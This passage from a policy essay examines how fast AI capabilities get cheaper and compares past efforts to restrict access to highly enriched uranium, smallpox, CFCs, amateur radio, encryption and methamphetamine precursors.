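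The largest estimate of the average comes from Epoch AI. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks, or standard tests, covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in doctoral-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents a question.

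The rate in that example is well above average, partly because prices fall fastest for new capabilities. According to 爱范儿's *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), a Chinese article about Epoch's findings, the cost of a capability that has just become the best available falls by 66% a quarter, or about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows after two years. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where the price of the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year and the price of the lowest band fell 1.7-fold. At those rates, a hundredfold fall would take 1.3 years for the highest band and 8.7 years for the lowest. An estimate that uses a single value of *g* may therefore put the first wave of new users too late and the last wave too early.

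Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running each model on a test by multiplying the amount of text it processed by the lowest available price. This accounts for newer models often producing more text before answering. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of achieving a given score with the best-value models fell five- to tenfold a year. They attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. For software engineering, they had data on too few models to be sure that the cost fell at all.

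Other studies find slower falls in the price per token, the short piece of text that providers charge for. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that list prices, adjusted for model quality, fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with an uncertainty range of 10% to 59%. Half of the fall came in two months, when new models entered the data, and prices did not fall from January to July 2026. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which covers a longer period, from early 2024 to October 2026, puts the fall at 71% a year.

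These results conflict less than they seem to. Zhu measures the general level of prices across the market, whereas Roodman tracks the cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score. Roodman's measure is more relevant to access, because an actor needs only one cheap supplier. But it depends on the benchmarks being reliable, and Zhu found signs that six of the nine he could check had leaked into developers' training data. A cheap new model trained on leaked test material may match an older model's score without matching its ability, which would make the measured fall in price too large.

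Both studies of token prices found that models already on sale hardly get cheaper. The price of a capability falls when a new model does the same work for less. Rationing that limited customers to models already on sale would therefore deny them most of the fall. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) thinks open models are less of a threat to the leading companies than they appear, since those companies' own models keep getting cheaper at any given level of performance. If he is right, many people will stay with hosted services that a provider can withdraw, even when they could run an open model instead.

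While AI output has become cheaper, the hardware behind it has become more expensive. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly price for Nvidia's H100 chip from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October 2026, and its prices for three newer chips by 19% to 21%, according to the Chinese business site 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. The H100's market price is hard to establish, because the typical advertised price that month was $3.53 an hour while customers were paying $2.74 in actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

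Memory chip prices have risen much more. Contract prices for DRAM, the main working memory of computers, rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, and are expected to rise a further 20% in the fourth, according to the financial site 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). Together these increases would triple the price within nine months. The market researcher TrendForce forecasts a smaller fourth-quarter rise of 10% to 15%. Its forecasts for 2027, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), imply a further rise of 8% to 31% over the year. Supply may remain short even as price increases slow. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expect shipments from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters.

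Memory is a large part of the cost of AI. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that it accounts for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. But rising hardware prices would stop access from widening only if they rose about as fast as algorithms improve. If compute became 17% more expensive every year, as the H100 did at Nebius, a threefold yearly gain from algorithms would shrink to about 2.6-fold, and the actor with $1 million would wait 4.9 years instead of 4.2.

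Biology needs its own cost figures. Roodman and Bye calculate that AI is getting cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing did, but sequencing only reads DNA. Someone who wants to build a virus from a published sequence, as a Canadian team did with a relative of smallpox, has to pay for synthesis, which writes DNA. Synthesis has historically become cheaper more slowly than sequencing, so the fall in sequencing prices is a poor guide to how fast access to dangerous pathogens is spreading.

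### Why the frontier gets more expensive

Although a fixed capability has become cheaper, the price of the best one available has risen. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose three- to eighteenfold a year. Both can happen at once. If each calculation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

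Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that access to frontier AI will become scarce. Abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos may be very cheap a year later, but the next Mythos need not be cheaper than the first. Leicht also argues that an ordinary software company wants as many customers as it can get because supplying one more costs almost nothing, whereas each extra user of a frontier model takes up scarce compute, so its developer has much less reason to serve small or troublesome customers. Leicht expects the newest models to go first to the US government and trusted American firms, and to reach everybody else only after some months.

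The supply of AI is growing quickly, so Leicht goes too far in calling access to frontier models a zero-sum game. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. But chip rental prices are rising, so supply is probably not keeping up with demand.

Researchers also disagree about how long high running costs will last. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that over seven years AI models have grown about 4,000-fold in size, while the number of times a model runs in each task has grown about 100,000-fold. Forecasts of AI agents' abilities usually leave out the cost of the work. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that it is often worthwhile to let a model work longer instead of training it further, but replies that the evidence is limited and that training methods have probably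 become much more efficient since the first models of this kind. A bill may also be higher only because the model did a longer task.

Whether high prices for frontier models protect anyone depends on the kind of harm. A model that can help someone make a pathogen remains just as able to do so after better models appear, so the protection depends on how quickly that ability becomes cheap. But the ability to break into a well-defended network loses some of its value as it spreads, because the defenders may have already used a newer model to find and repair the weaknesses.

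Pilz, Heim and Brown therefore suggest that large developers use their lead to build defences before weaker models with the same dangerous ability become common. They doubt that this would work everywhere, because even a very capable model might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one. Where defence is possible, defenders have roughly the waiting time given by the formula. At *g* = 10, defenders who learn of a capability when it costs $100 million have about two years before an actor with $1 million can build it, unless someone publishes or steals the weights first.

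## Cases in which access was narrowed again

Governments have sometimes taken a technology away from people who were already using it. The four cases here are a bomb material, a virus, a group of industrial chemicals and a radio transmitter that teenagers built at home. All four had already spread, unlike the weapons that states chose never to build. These cases were picked in hindsight because the controls worked, so they can help explain why controls succeed but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

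### Highly enriched uranium in research reactors

Research reactors produce neutrons, which scientists use to study materials and make medical isotopes. Many of these reactors ran on highly enriched uranium (HEU), in which at least 20% of the uranium is the isotope uranium-235. This high concentration lets a compact core produce an intense stream of neutrons, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016), but it also makes HEU suitable for a crude nuclear weapon.

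The United States began exporting research reactors in the 1950s with fuel too weakly enriched for a bomb. Designers then wanted more power and switched to highly enriched uranium (HEU), which the United States, the Soviet Union and other nuclear powers exported for decades (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Civilian HEU Reduction and Elimination Resource Collection*, 2017). The reactors mostly belonged to universities and research institutes, which bought their fuel from a handful of states. India's nuclear test in 1974 alarmed the suppliers, and in 1978 both superpowers started programmes to convert the reactors they had supplied so that they could run on low-enriched fuel. After the attacks of September 2001, governments worried more about terrorists stealing HEU.

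A reactor can keep working on less enriched fuel if the fuel holds more uranium in the same volume. Its performance depends largely on how much uranium-235 each cubic centimetre of fuel contains, which is the enrichment multiplied by the density of uranium in the fuel. Fuel enriched to 19.75% therefore needs about 4.7 times the uranium density (93/19.75) to contain as much uranium-235 as fuel enriched to 93%. In practice it needs a little more, because the extra uranium-238 absorbs some neutrons. Many older reactors used fuel with the uranium spread thinly through aluminium, which left room to add more uranium.

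Other reactors had no such room, so engineers had to invent new fuels for them. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American conversion and removal programmes, describes one example in *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025). Two reactor cores at Kyoto University needed a new alloy of uranium and molybdenum. A Korean institute made the alloy into powder, and a French company pressed and sealed it in aluminium. The collaboration took a decade.

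Suppliers could put pressure on operators in two ways. Reactors use up their fuel, so operators need new supplies, and from 1992 US law barred HEU exports to foreign reactors whose operators had not committed to convert. From 1996, the United States also offered to take back used American fuel, which is expensive and awkward to store, but only from operators who agreed to convert. The take-back offer probably mattered more than the law, which came too late to explain most of the fall in US exports. Those exports had peaked at nearly three tons a year in the late 1960s and were already down to a few tens of kilograms or less by the early 1990s.

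Price did little to discourage the use of highly enriched uranium (HEU). The James Martin Center noted in 2017 that making molybdenum-99, the source of the most widely used medical isotope, was still cheaper with HEU than without it. The US government covered some of the difference for producers, and the National Nuclear Security Administration reports that all the major producers had stopped using HEU by 2023. Enriching uranium has become much cheaper since the 1960s, as centrifuges have replaced older methods that used far more electricity, but it still takes an industrial plant that a university could not build unnoticed.

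Inspectors can check the removal of uranium well because they can weigh, seal and follow it. When Nigeria gave up its highly enriched uranium (HEU) in 2018, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) watched technicians load the fuel into a cask for its flight to China, which had supplied it. Finding out how much remained elsewhere was harder. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *GAO report on U.S. ability to account for its nuclear material overseas* (2011) quotes auditors from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), who found that US agencies could not fully account for American nuclear material abroad because the export agreements did not require systematic reporting. The United States had been exporting HEU for about half a century before it published an inventory of that material overseas. The Department of Energy published the first one in 2013, according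 to updates on the web page for GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011).

Since 1996, NNSA and its predecessor offices have removed more than 7,350 kg of HEU and plutonium or confirmed that others disposed of it (NNSA, 2026). The IAEA's total of more than 6,930 kg, cited in World Nuclear News' *Joint effort sees research reactor fuel removed from Venezuela*, is lower because it leaves out plutonium. NNSA's *45 kilograms of highly enriched uranium safely removed from Japan* (2022) gives an earlier total of nearly 7,275 kg and estimates that this was enough for about 325 nuclear weapons. Operators have converted or shut down 111 reactors and isotope plants. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, 34 countries and Taiwan had given up all their HEU by 2024, while 22 countries still had at least a kilogram in civilian stocks.

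Removals have slowed sharply. NNSA (2018) put the total at over 6,725 kg in December 2018, so the programme added about 150 kg a year until August 2022 and about 20 kg a year after that. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* sets a target of 15 kg for 2027. The material that was easy to remove has gone, and much of the rest belongs to operators who have good reasons to keep it or nowhere to send it. *Current Status of the Russian Research Reactor Fuel Return Program*, a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, reports that 63 operations had returned almost 2,300 kg to Russia and cleared 12 countries, but that Russian-origin HEU remained in Kazakhstan, Belarus, Germany, North Korea and China.

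The reactors with the strongest neutron beams have been the slowest to convert, since the US programme promises that conversion will not significantly harm a reactor's performance. In 2008 NNSA expected to finish converting them by 2018, but by 2014 the date had slipped to 2035. Germany's FRM II reactor started up on HEU in 2005, 27 years after the conversion programmes began, and still uses it. Its French fuel manufacturer has made the first trial plates of a replacement fuel, but with depleted uranium, and enriched plates are not due to be tested in a reactor until 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *Fuel plates milestone for FRM-II conversion* (2026). Belgium is closer to converting its BR2 reactor. *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel* (gHale, 2026) reports that the operator has submitted a safety assessment for running it on less enriched fuel.

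Venezuela shows that the count of cleared countries can be wrong. Governments announced in 2016 that Latin America and the Caribbean were free of HEU, but in 2026 NNSA removed 13.5 kg from a Venezuelan reactor that had been idle since 1991. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026), Britain had supplied this material, which was enriched to just above 20%, and American teams had removed only the US-origin fuel in 1998 and 1999. Uranium this close to the HEU threshold is poor bomb material, so the missed material posed little danger.

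The oldest reactor conversions have lasted for more than forty years. A country that has given up its highly enriched uranium can get more only if a supplier relents or it builds its own enrichment plant. Iran took the second route and began enriching uranium to 60% in 2021. The conversion programme removed a material that universities could not replace, but it could not stop a determined state from making its own. It also did not cover the nuclear powers' military stocks, which total well over a thousand tonnes.

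### Smallpox virus

By the end of the 1970s, the smallpox virus survived only in laboratories, as far as anyone knew. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. *Post-Eradication Operations*, a chapter in WHO's history of the campaign, reports that 75 laboratories held the virus in 1975, seven in December 1979, four at the end of 1981 and two from the start of 1984, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow. Russia moved its stock to a laboratory in Siberia in 1994.

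WHO had no power to confiscate samples, so it asked laboratories to destroy them or send them to one of a few approved centres. Most had little reason to refuse. They no longer had patients to diagnose, and vaccine makers did not need the smallpox virus, because the vaccine contains a different and much milder virus called vaccinia. In 1978 smallpox escaped from a university laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer, Janet Parker. After that, keeping samples that nobody was studying seemed to carry risk and no benefit.

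South Africa was harder to persuade to destroy its stocks of smallpox virus. It was politically isolated, and its health authorities feared that they could not diagnose a suspected case without the virus. Keith Dumbell, a British virologist, supplied them with copied fragments of the virus's DNA, which could be used for diagnosis but could not reproduce. The government destroyed its stocks in December 1983, with Dumbell as a witness. Like low-enriched fuel for the reactors, the fragments met the holder's legitimate need without the dangerous material.

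The rising cost of storing the virus safely also helped WHO at the time. The Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) describes the required facilities, with sealed rooms, filtered air and showers between changing rooms. The United States had only two such facilities for many years. A laboratory with no smallpox research to do was unlikely to pay for one just to keep old samples.

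WHO inspectors began visiting the laboratories that held smallpox virus in 1978 and found that even highly trained staff sometimes had trouble running them safely. WHO still inspects both repositories every two years and keeps an inventory of their samples, according to its *Smallpox*. Since 1994, its recommendations have barred any other laboratory from holding more than 20% of the virus's genome.

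However, inspecting declared stocks does not reveal undeclared ones. In 2014 workers clearing out a storeroom on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health found six forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, two of which still contained live virus. A far worse breach may have taken place in the Soviet Union, one of the two countries that WHO trusted to keep the virus. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said that the programme had produced large quantities of smallpox virus as a weapon in the 1980s.

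The two laboratories are therefore only the official holders, and nobody knows how many others exist. Even so, the consolidation has held for over forty years, there has been no outbreak since the one in Birmingham, and a careless researcher today has almost no chance of coming across the virus.

Neither repository has given up its stock. WHO's expert committee recommended destroying the remaining virus several times from 1986 onwards, and in 1994 it set a target date of June 1996. The World Health Assembly put this off until June 1999. In January 1999 five of the committee's nine members voted for immediate destruction, two wanted to review the question after five years and two wanted to keep the virus indefinitely. Supporters of keeping it argued that scientists needed live virus to develop drugs and vaccines in case someone had a secret stock, which was difficult to rule out.

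### The horsepox synthesis of 2017

In July 2017 the magazine *Science* reported that a team led by the virologist David Evans, at the University of Alberta, had made horsepox virus without a sample of it. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that is not known to pose a serious danger to people, and many scientists think it has died out in nature. The work cost about $100,000. Evans had told a WHO advisory committee about it in November 2016, and the journal *PLOS ONE* published the study in January 2018.

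WHO's control over smallpox depends on guarding physical samples. If a laboratory can make a closely related virus without a sample, two guarded freezers may no longer be the only source of smallpox. Many organisations can afford the $100,000 price, and the cost formula suggests that many more will be able to as the price falls.

Fewer people could probably do the same than the cost figure suggests, because it leaves out the years an experienced laboratory had spent learning to work with poxviruses. The WHO committee played this down, reporting that the project had required neither exceptional skill nor much time or money. Other scientists thought the committee had underrated the tacit knowledge involved. The two sides disagree more about how soon the danger will become widespread than about whether it will, since money is already a minor obstacle and skill tends to become less of one as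 equipment improves.

The policy response has been modest. WHO's rules on smallpox DNA did not cover horsepox, and they bind a laboratory only if its own government enforces them. Policymakers therefore shifted their attention from stored virus samples to the companies that sell synthetic DNA, which can check what customers order and who they are. Many large suppliers had already done this voluntarily since 2009. The US government updated its guidance for them in 2023. In April 2024 it issued a framework under which federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screen orders, and in May 2025 the president signed an executive order requiring officials to revise it. Horsepox was only one of several reasons for these measures, but critics of voluntary screening often cited it.

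The synthesis also weakened the case for destroying the last official stocks. A WHO expert group had already concluded in 2015 that advances in synthesis meant the risk of smallpox returning could never be eliminated. Destroying the stocks would still remove the risk of an accident or theft at the two repositories, but it could no longer make the virus permanently unavailable.

### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

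Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, clean electronics and make insulating foam. After release, CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart. This frees chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. By the mid-1980s hundreds of millions of people owned something that contained CFCs, but only a few companies made the chemicals. DuPont alone produced about a quarter of the world's supply.

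In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which controlled new supply and left existing refrigerators alone. It limits each country's production and its consumption, defined as

consumption = production + imports − exports.

The original Montreal Protocol would only have halved CFC use. Governments tightened it in 1990 and 1992, so that rich countries stopped nearly all production and consumption by 1996, and developing countries had until 2010. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a strong reason to join. A fund paid for factories in developing countries to stop using CFCs. Every country in the United Nations eventually ratified the treaty.

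Reported production of CFCs fell from over a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s to almost nothing by 2010. The ozone layer responds slowly because CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere. In their 2022 assessment for members of the Montreal Protocol, scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

Substitutes made much of this possible, and the prospect of a ban helped to create them. DuPont had looked for alternatives in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when the threat of regulation receded and the alternatives looked too expensive to sell. It resumed the work in 1986 as a treaty became likely. Aerosol makers switched to cheap hydrocarbons, many electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning, and refrigerator makers adopted new gases called hydrofluorocarbons.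 These gases do not deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, and in 2016 governments amended the treaty to cut their use as well.

CFCs were cheap to make, so the United States raised their price with a tax, introduced in 1990, that soon exceeded their original price. As legal supplies shrank, smugglers brought in CFCs, mainly for old car air conditioners, from countries that still allowed production. The smuggling declined as those cars were scrapped and production elsewhere ended.

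For most of the treaty's history, the main check on compliance was the figures that governments reported about themselves. But CFCs also mix into the air, where any scientist with the right instruments can measure them. If *M* is the mass of a CFC in the atmosphere, Δ*M* its change over a year and *τ* the average time that a molecule survives, then the year's emissions *E* are

*E* = Δ*M* + *M*/*τ*.

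In 2012 the atmosphere held about 5 million tonnes of CFC-11, a variety used mainly in foam, and its atmospheric lifetime, *τ*, was about 50 years. Natural processes therefore destroyed about 100,000 tonnes a year. If the total falls by only 45,000 tonnes in a year, new emissions must have replaced the other 55,000. Old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11 for decades, so emissions of this size don't prove that anyone is breaking the treaty. But the leaks should shrink as the old stock runs down.

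*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) reported that the decline of CFC-11 in the air had slowed by about half after 2012. It estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Changes in air circulation could explain only part of the slowdown, and the most likely explanation was that somebody was making CFC-11 again.

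In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted to using CFC-11 in foam. Several said it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and worked better. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby and colleagues, 2019) then used computer models of the weather to trace pulses of polluted air, recorded on a South Korean and a Japanese island, back to their source. It found that emissions from eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, which was 40% to 60% of the global increase. The rest may have come from elsewhere in China or from regions that no station was close enough to observe.

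China inspected foam manufacturers, demolished illegal production sites, prosecuted offenders and began building its own monitoring stations. Two studies in *Nature* in 2021 found that by 2019, CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level and annual global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes since 2018. The speed of the fall suggests that enforcement caused most of it, since leaks from old foam could not have dropped so quickly.

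The illegal production of CFC-11 lasted about six years before the authorities acted on it, partly because scientists needed several years of data to rule out other explanations. It never came close to restoring the old trade, since even at its height the extra emissions were little more than 1% of the world's former CFC production. Some of the illegal CFC-11 is still in the walls of buildings and will leak out over the coming decades. The ban has lasted thirty years in rich countries and sixteen in developing ones.

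### Amateur radio in the United States

Before 1912 anyone in the United States could build a radio transmitter and use it on any wavelength. Thousands of people did, many of them schoolboys. They sent Morse code by making electric sparks jump across a gap, which spread the signal over a wide range of wavelengths, so an amateur messaging a friend could drown out a ship several miles away. The navy complained for years about interference and about hoaxers who sent false distress calls or orders to its ships. When the *Titanic* sank in April 1912, confused radio traffic added to public alarm, and Congress restricted access to the airwaves a few months later.

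The Radio Act of 1912 required a licence for each transmitting station and its operator. It confined amateurs to wavelengths of 200 metres or less and limited their power to one kilowatt, or half that near a naval station. Engineers considered such short waves nearly useless over long distances, so the navy and commercial companies gave up little by leaving them to amateurs. An unlicensed operator could be fined up to $500 and lose the equipment. Only transmitting required a licence, so anyone could still own an unused transmitter or operate a receiver. The Act rationed access fairly generously, because an amateur who met the requirements could normally get a licence.

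Radio parts were cheap and getting cheaper, and magazines printed instructions for building a set. A government could not have stopped people from making transmitters, but it didn't have to, because a transmitter is useful only when it sends out a signal that strangers can receive. An inspector can find it without searching anyone's home, using a loop of wire as an aerial. The strength of the received signal varies roughly with cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the plane of the loop and the direction of the transmitter, so the signal vanishes at 90°. The inspector turns the loop until this happens, draws a line on a map at right angles to the loop, and repeats this from a second place. The transmitter lies where the lines cross. More power carries the signal further, which also lets more people find the sender.

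Direction-finding equipment was still new in 1912, and the government had only a few inspectors for the whole country. The inspectors relied heavily on complaints from other operators and on spotting the long aerials outside amateurs' houses. Many amateurs also helped to enforce the rules, since a licence protected their hobby from calls to abolish it.

The law's effectiveness before the war is hard to measure because nobody had counted the transmitters that existed before licensing. Some people certainly kept transmitting without a licence. By 1917 there were over 13,000 licensed amateurs, according to Susan Douglas's *Inventing American Broadcasting* (1987), and perhaps 150,000 other people had receivers. The number of users had grown, although the law had narrowed what they were allowed to do.

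When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the government went much further. It ordered all radio amateurs to shut down their stations and take down their aerials, and it banned private receivers as well. The ban on transmitting was much easier to enforce than the ban on receiving, since a receiver gives off little or no signal and an aerial can be hidden in an attic. Patriotism and fear of being taken for a spy probably did more to stop people listening than any inspection could. The government allowed receiving again in April 1919 and transmitting from October. The hobby recovered quickly because most amateurs had kept their skills and the army and navy had trained thousands more operators.

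In the early 1920s amateurs discovered that the short waves they had been given could cross the Atlantic with modest power. Companies and governments then wanted those wavelengths too, and amateurs ended up with a set of narrow bands. Licensing broke down briefly in 1926, when a court ruled that the 1912 law did not let the government assign wavelengths to broadcasters. Congress replaced the law the following year. The government silenced amateurs again from December 1941 until late 1945. Amateurs still need a licence to transmit, although transmitters are now inexpensive.

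## Cases in which controls failed or wore away

Licences, registers and limits on supply have also failed. The United States restricted exports of encryption, sales of chemicals used to make methamphetamine, and private ownership of machine guns. It also tried to buy back anti-aircraft missiles it had given to fighters in Afghanistan. All four efforts reduced access for some people, but the effect lasted only months in one case and several decades in another.

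### Encryption exports

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s it belonged almost entirely to governments and their armed forces. Then IBM researchers developed a method that the US government adopted in 1977 as its Data Encryption Standard (DES). Academics also invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) traces the government's response. Whitfield Diffie helped invent public-key cryptography, and both he and Landau opposed the government's controls on encryption.

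The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted legal power over encryption research and its publication, but got only a voluntary arrangement under which researchers could send it their papers. Products were easier to control. US law classed encryption as a munition, so American companies needed individual approval for their exports and had to name the final customer. Approval could take months, and companies that sold through resellers often did not know who that customer was. Officials did not have to consider whether the buyer could get an equally good product from another country.

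The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad. Making a strong version for home and a weak one for export cost extra and made it clear to foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Many companies therefore offered weak encryption, or none, to all their customers.

In 1992 the government agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, to quickly clear products whose keys had no more than 40 bits. A key of *k* bits has 2^*k* possible values, so there are about a trillion 40-bit keys, and a personal computer in 1992 could try them all in roughly a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so trying every 56-bit key takes 2^16, or about 65,000, times as long.

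A limit of this kind weakens as computing gets cheaper. If computers of the same price double in speed every two years, the month shrinks to about two days by 2000. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, found a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. Two months later the government stopped restricting most exports of 56-bit products. By then customers wanted 128 bits, and they saw no reason to accept less because long keys took hardly any more computing to use than short ones.

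The government could check compliance fairly easily when a company sold the software, because the company had a known address and could lose foreign sales. It had much more trouble with free software. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email program with far longer keys than the export rules allowed, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors kept the case before a grand jury for more than a year and then dropped it without explanation. MIT Press published PGP's source code, the text that programmers write, as a book in a typeface that scanners could read easily, and the government did not challenge it.

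Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, went to court for the right to publish an encryption program online without a licence. A district court ruled for him in 1996 and an appeals court did so in 1999, but the appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then changed the rules and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide, so the panel never reheard it. The Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether the government could require a licence to publish source code.

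Meanwhile, the US government offered to let companies use stronger encryption if it could access the keys. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper system, which had 80-bit keys and built-in government access, but few adopted it. From 1997 it let companies export DES products if they promised to develop ways of recovering the keys. It backed away from that condition in 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001).

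Pressure from business ended the policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes how industry and privacy groups lobbied Congress for years. In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls got through five House committees. That September Vice President Al Gore, whose presidential campaign needed Silicon Valley's support, announced that the administration would relax the rules itself. WilmerHale's *New Encryption Export Regulations May Be Changed Again Soon* reports that the new rules of January 2000 let companies export encryption of any strength to private customers after a single review, except to a few embargoed countries. Anyone who published source code only had to notify the government. Many sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, as did products for protecting national communications networks, whose traffic the NSA most wanted to intercept.

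Code-sharing and commercial pressure defeated different parts of the policy. Code-sharing gave strong encryption to anyone abroad who was willing to install and learn an awkward program. It also let foreign programmers add encryption to an American operating system that had been exported without any. But the limits on commercial products lasted more than eight years after PGP appeared, and most people used only the encryption that came with their software. For them, the companies ended the restriction, with help from Congress. The two causes overlap, because foreign companies could threaten to take business from American ones only after the methods were public. Even so, people who cite PGP as proof that export controls on AI models must fail are relying on the part of this history that affected the fewest users.

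Nobody measured how much encryption the controls had prevented. Diffie and Landau judge that the controls succeeded for forty of their fifty years, and observe that in 2000 only a minuscule share of the world's communications was encrypted at all. They attribute some of that to technical difficulty and poor returns on investment rather than to the controls. The relaxation lasted even after the attacks of September 2001, when Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls but neither the administration nor other members of Congress supported the idea. The old rules also left security weaknesses. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the short keys of the 1990s.

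The absence of a substitute gave way first, when PGP appeared in 1991, and political support followed in 1999.

### Methamphetamine precursors

Many small laboratories made methamphetamine in the United States in the 1990s, and police could not find them all. But the laboratories needed precursors, the chemicals used to make the drug, and these came from a much smaller number of legitimate companies. These chemicals were also in common cold medicines, so a complete ban would have hurt millions of harmless users. The government instead required distributors to register and keep records that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) could inspect.

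In May 1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that may have provided more than half the precursors used to make methamphetamine nationwide. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, used the closure as a natural experiment. They compared the drug's price and purity before and after the closure, along with hospital and drug-treatment admissions, arrests, and drug tests of arrestees. Because the closure was sudden, a sharp change in these figures at that moment was probably its effect and not part of a longer trend.

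| Measure | Change after the closure | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Near their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Near their old level within 18 months |

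At 20% purity, a user needed 4.5 times as much powder to get the same amount of the drug as before. The low purity probably helps explain why admissions stayed low for much longer than the price stayed high. Methamphetamine use among arrestees also fell, by 55%. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

Pollack remarked in *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* that evidence this direct on whether enforcement reduces the supply of a drug is rare. However, *Precursor to crime*, a thesis from Baylor University, points out that Dobkin and Nicosia used data only from California, and a comparison over time cannot entirely rule out some other change in the same months. Still, price, purity and hospital admissions are unlikely to have all moved so far at once for unrelated reasons.

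The 1995 action closed two wholesalers and inconvenienced almost no one with a cold, so it may have been well worth doing if it halved hospital admissions for even part of eighteen months. The restrictions on pharmacy customers came later, and the evidence for them is worse. Marginal Revolution's blog post *The War on Drugs* (2009) mixed the two policies when it took the study as a sign that Americans had got little in return for the laws that made cold medicine harder to buy.

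A federal law of 2006 moved cold medicines used to make methamphetamine behind the counter, limited how much each customer could buy and made pharmacies check identification. State limits on such sales cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by about 36%, but there was no sign that people used less of the drug. Some states went further and required a prescription. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker compared methamphetamine prices under such a law with an estimate of prices without it, and found no effect. They concluded that prescription-only laws can reduce the number of small laboratories but are unlikely to change use much, since production may move elsewhere. Having fewer laboratories still reduces fires and toxic waste in people's homes.

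According to DEA figures in *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*, American production of methamphetamine fell by 56% between 2010 and 2015, while Mexico became the main supplier. The price of a pure gram fell from $152 to $66 between 2007 and 2015, and purity rose from 56% to 92%.

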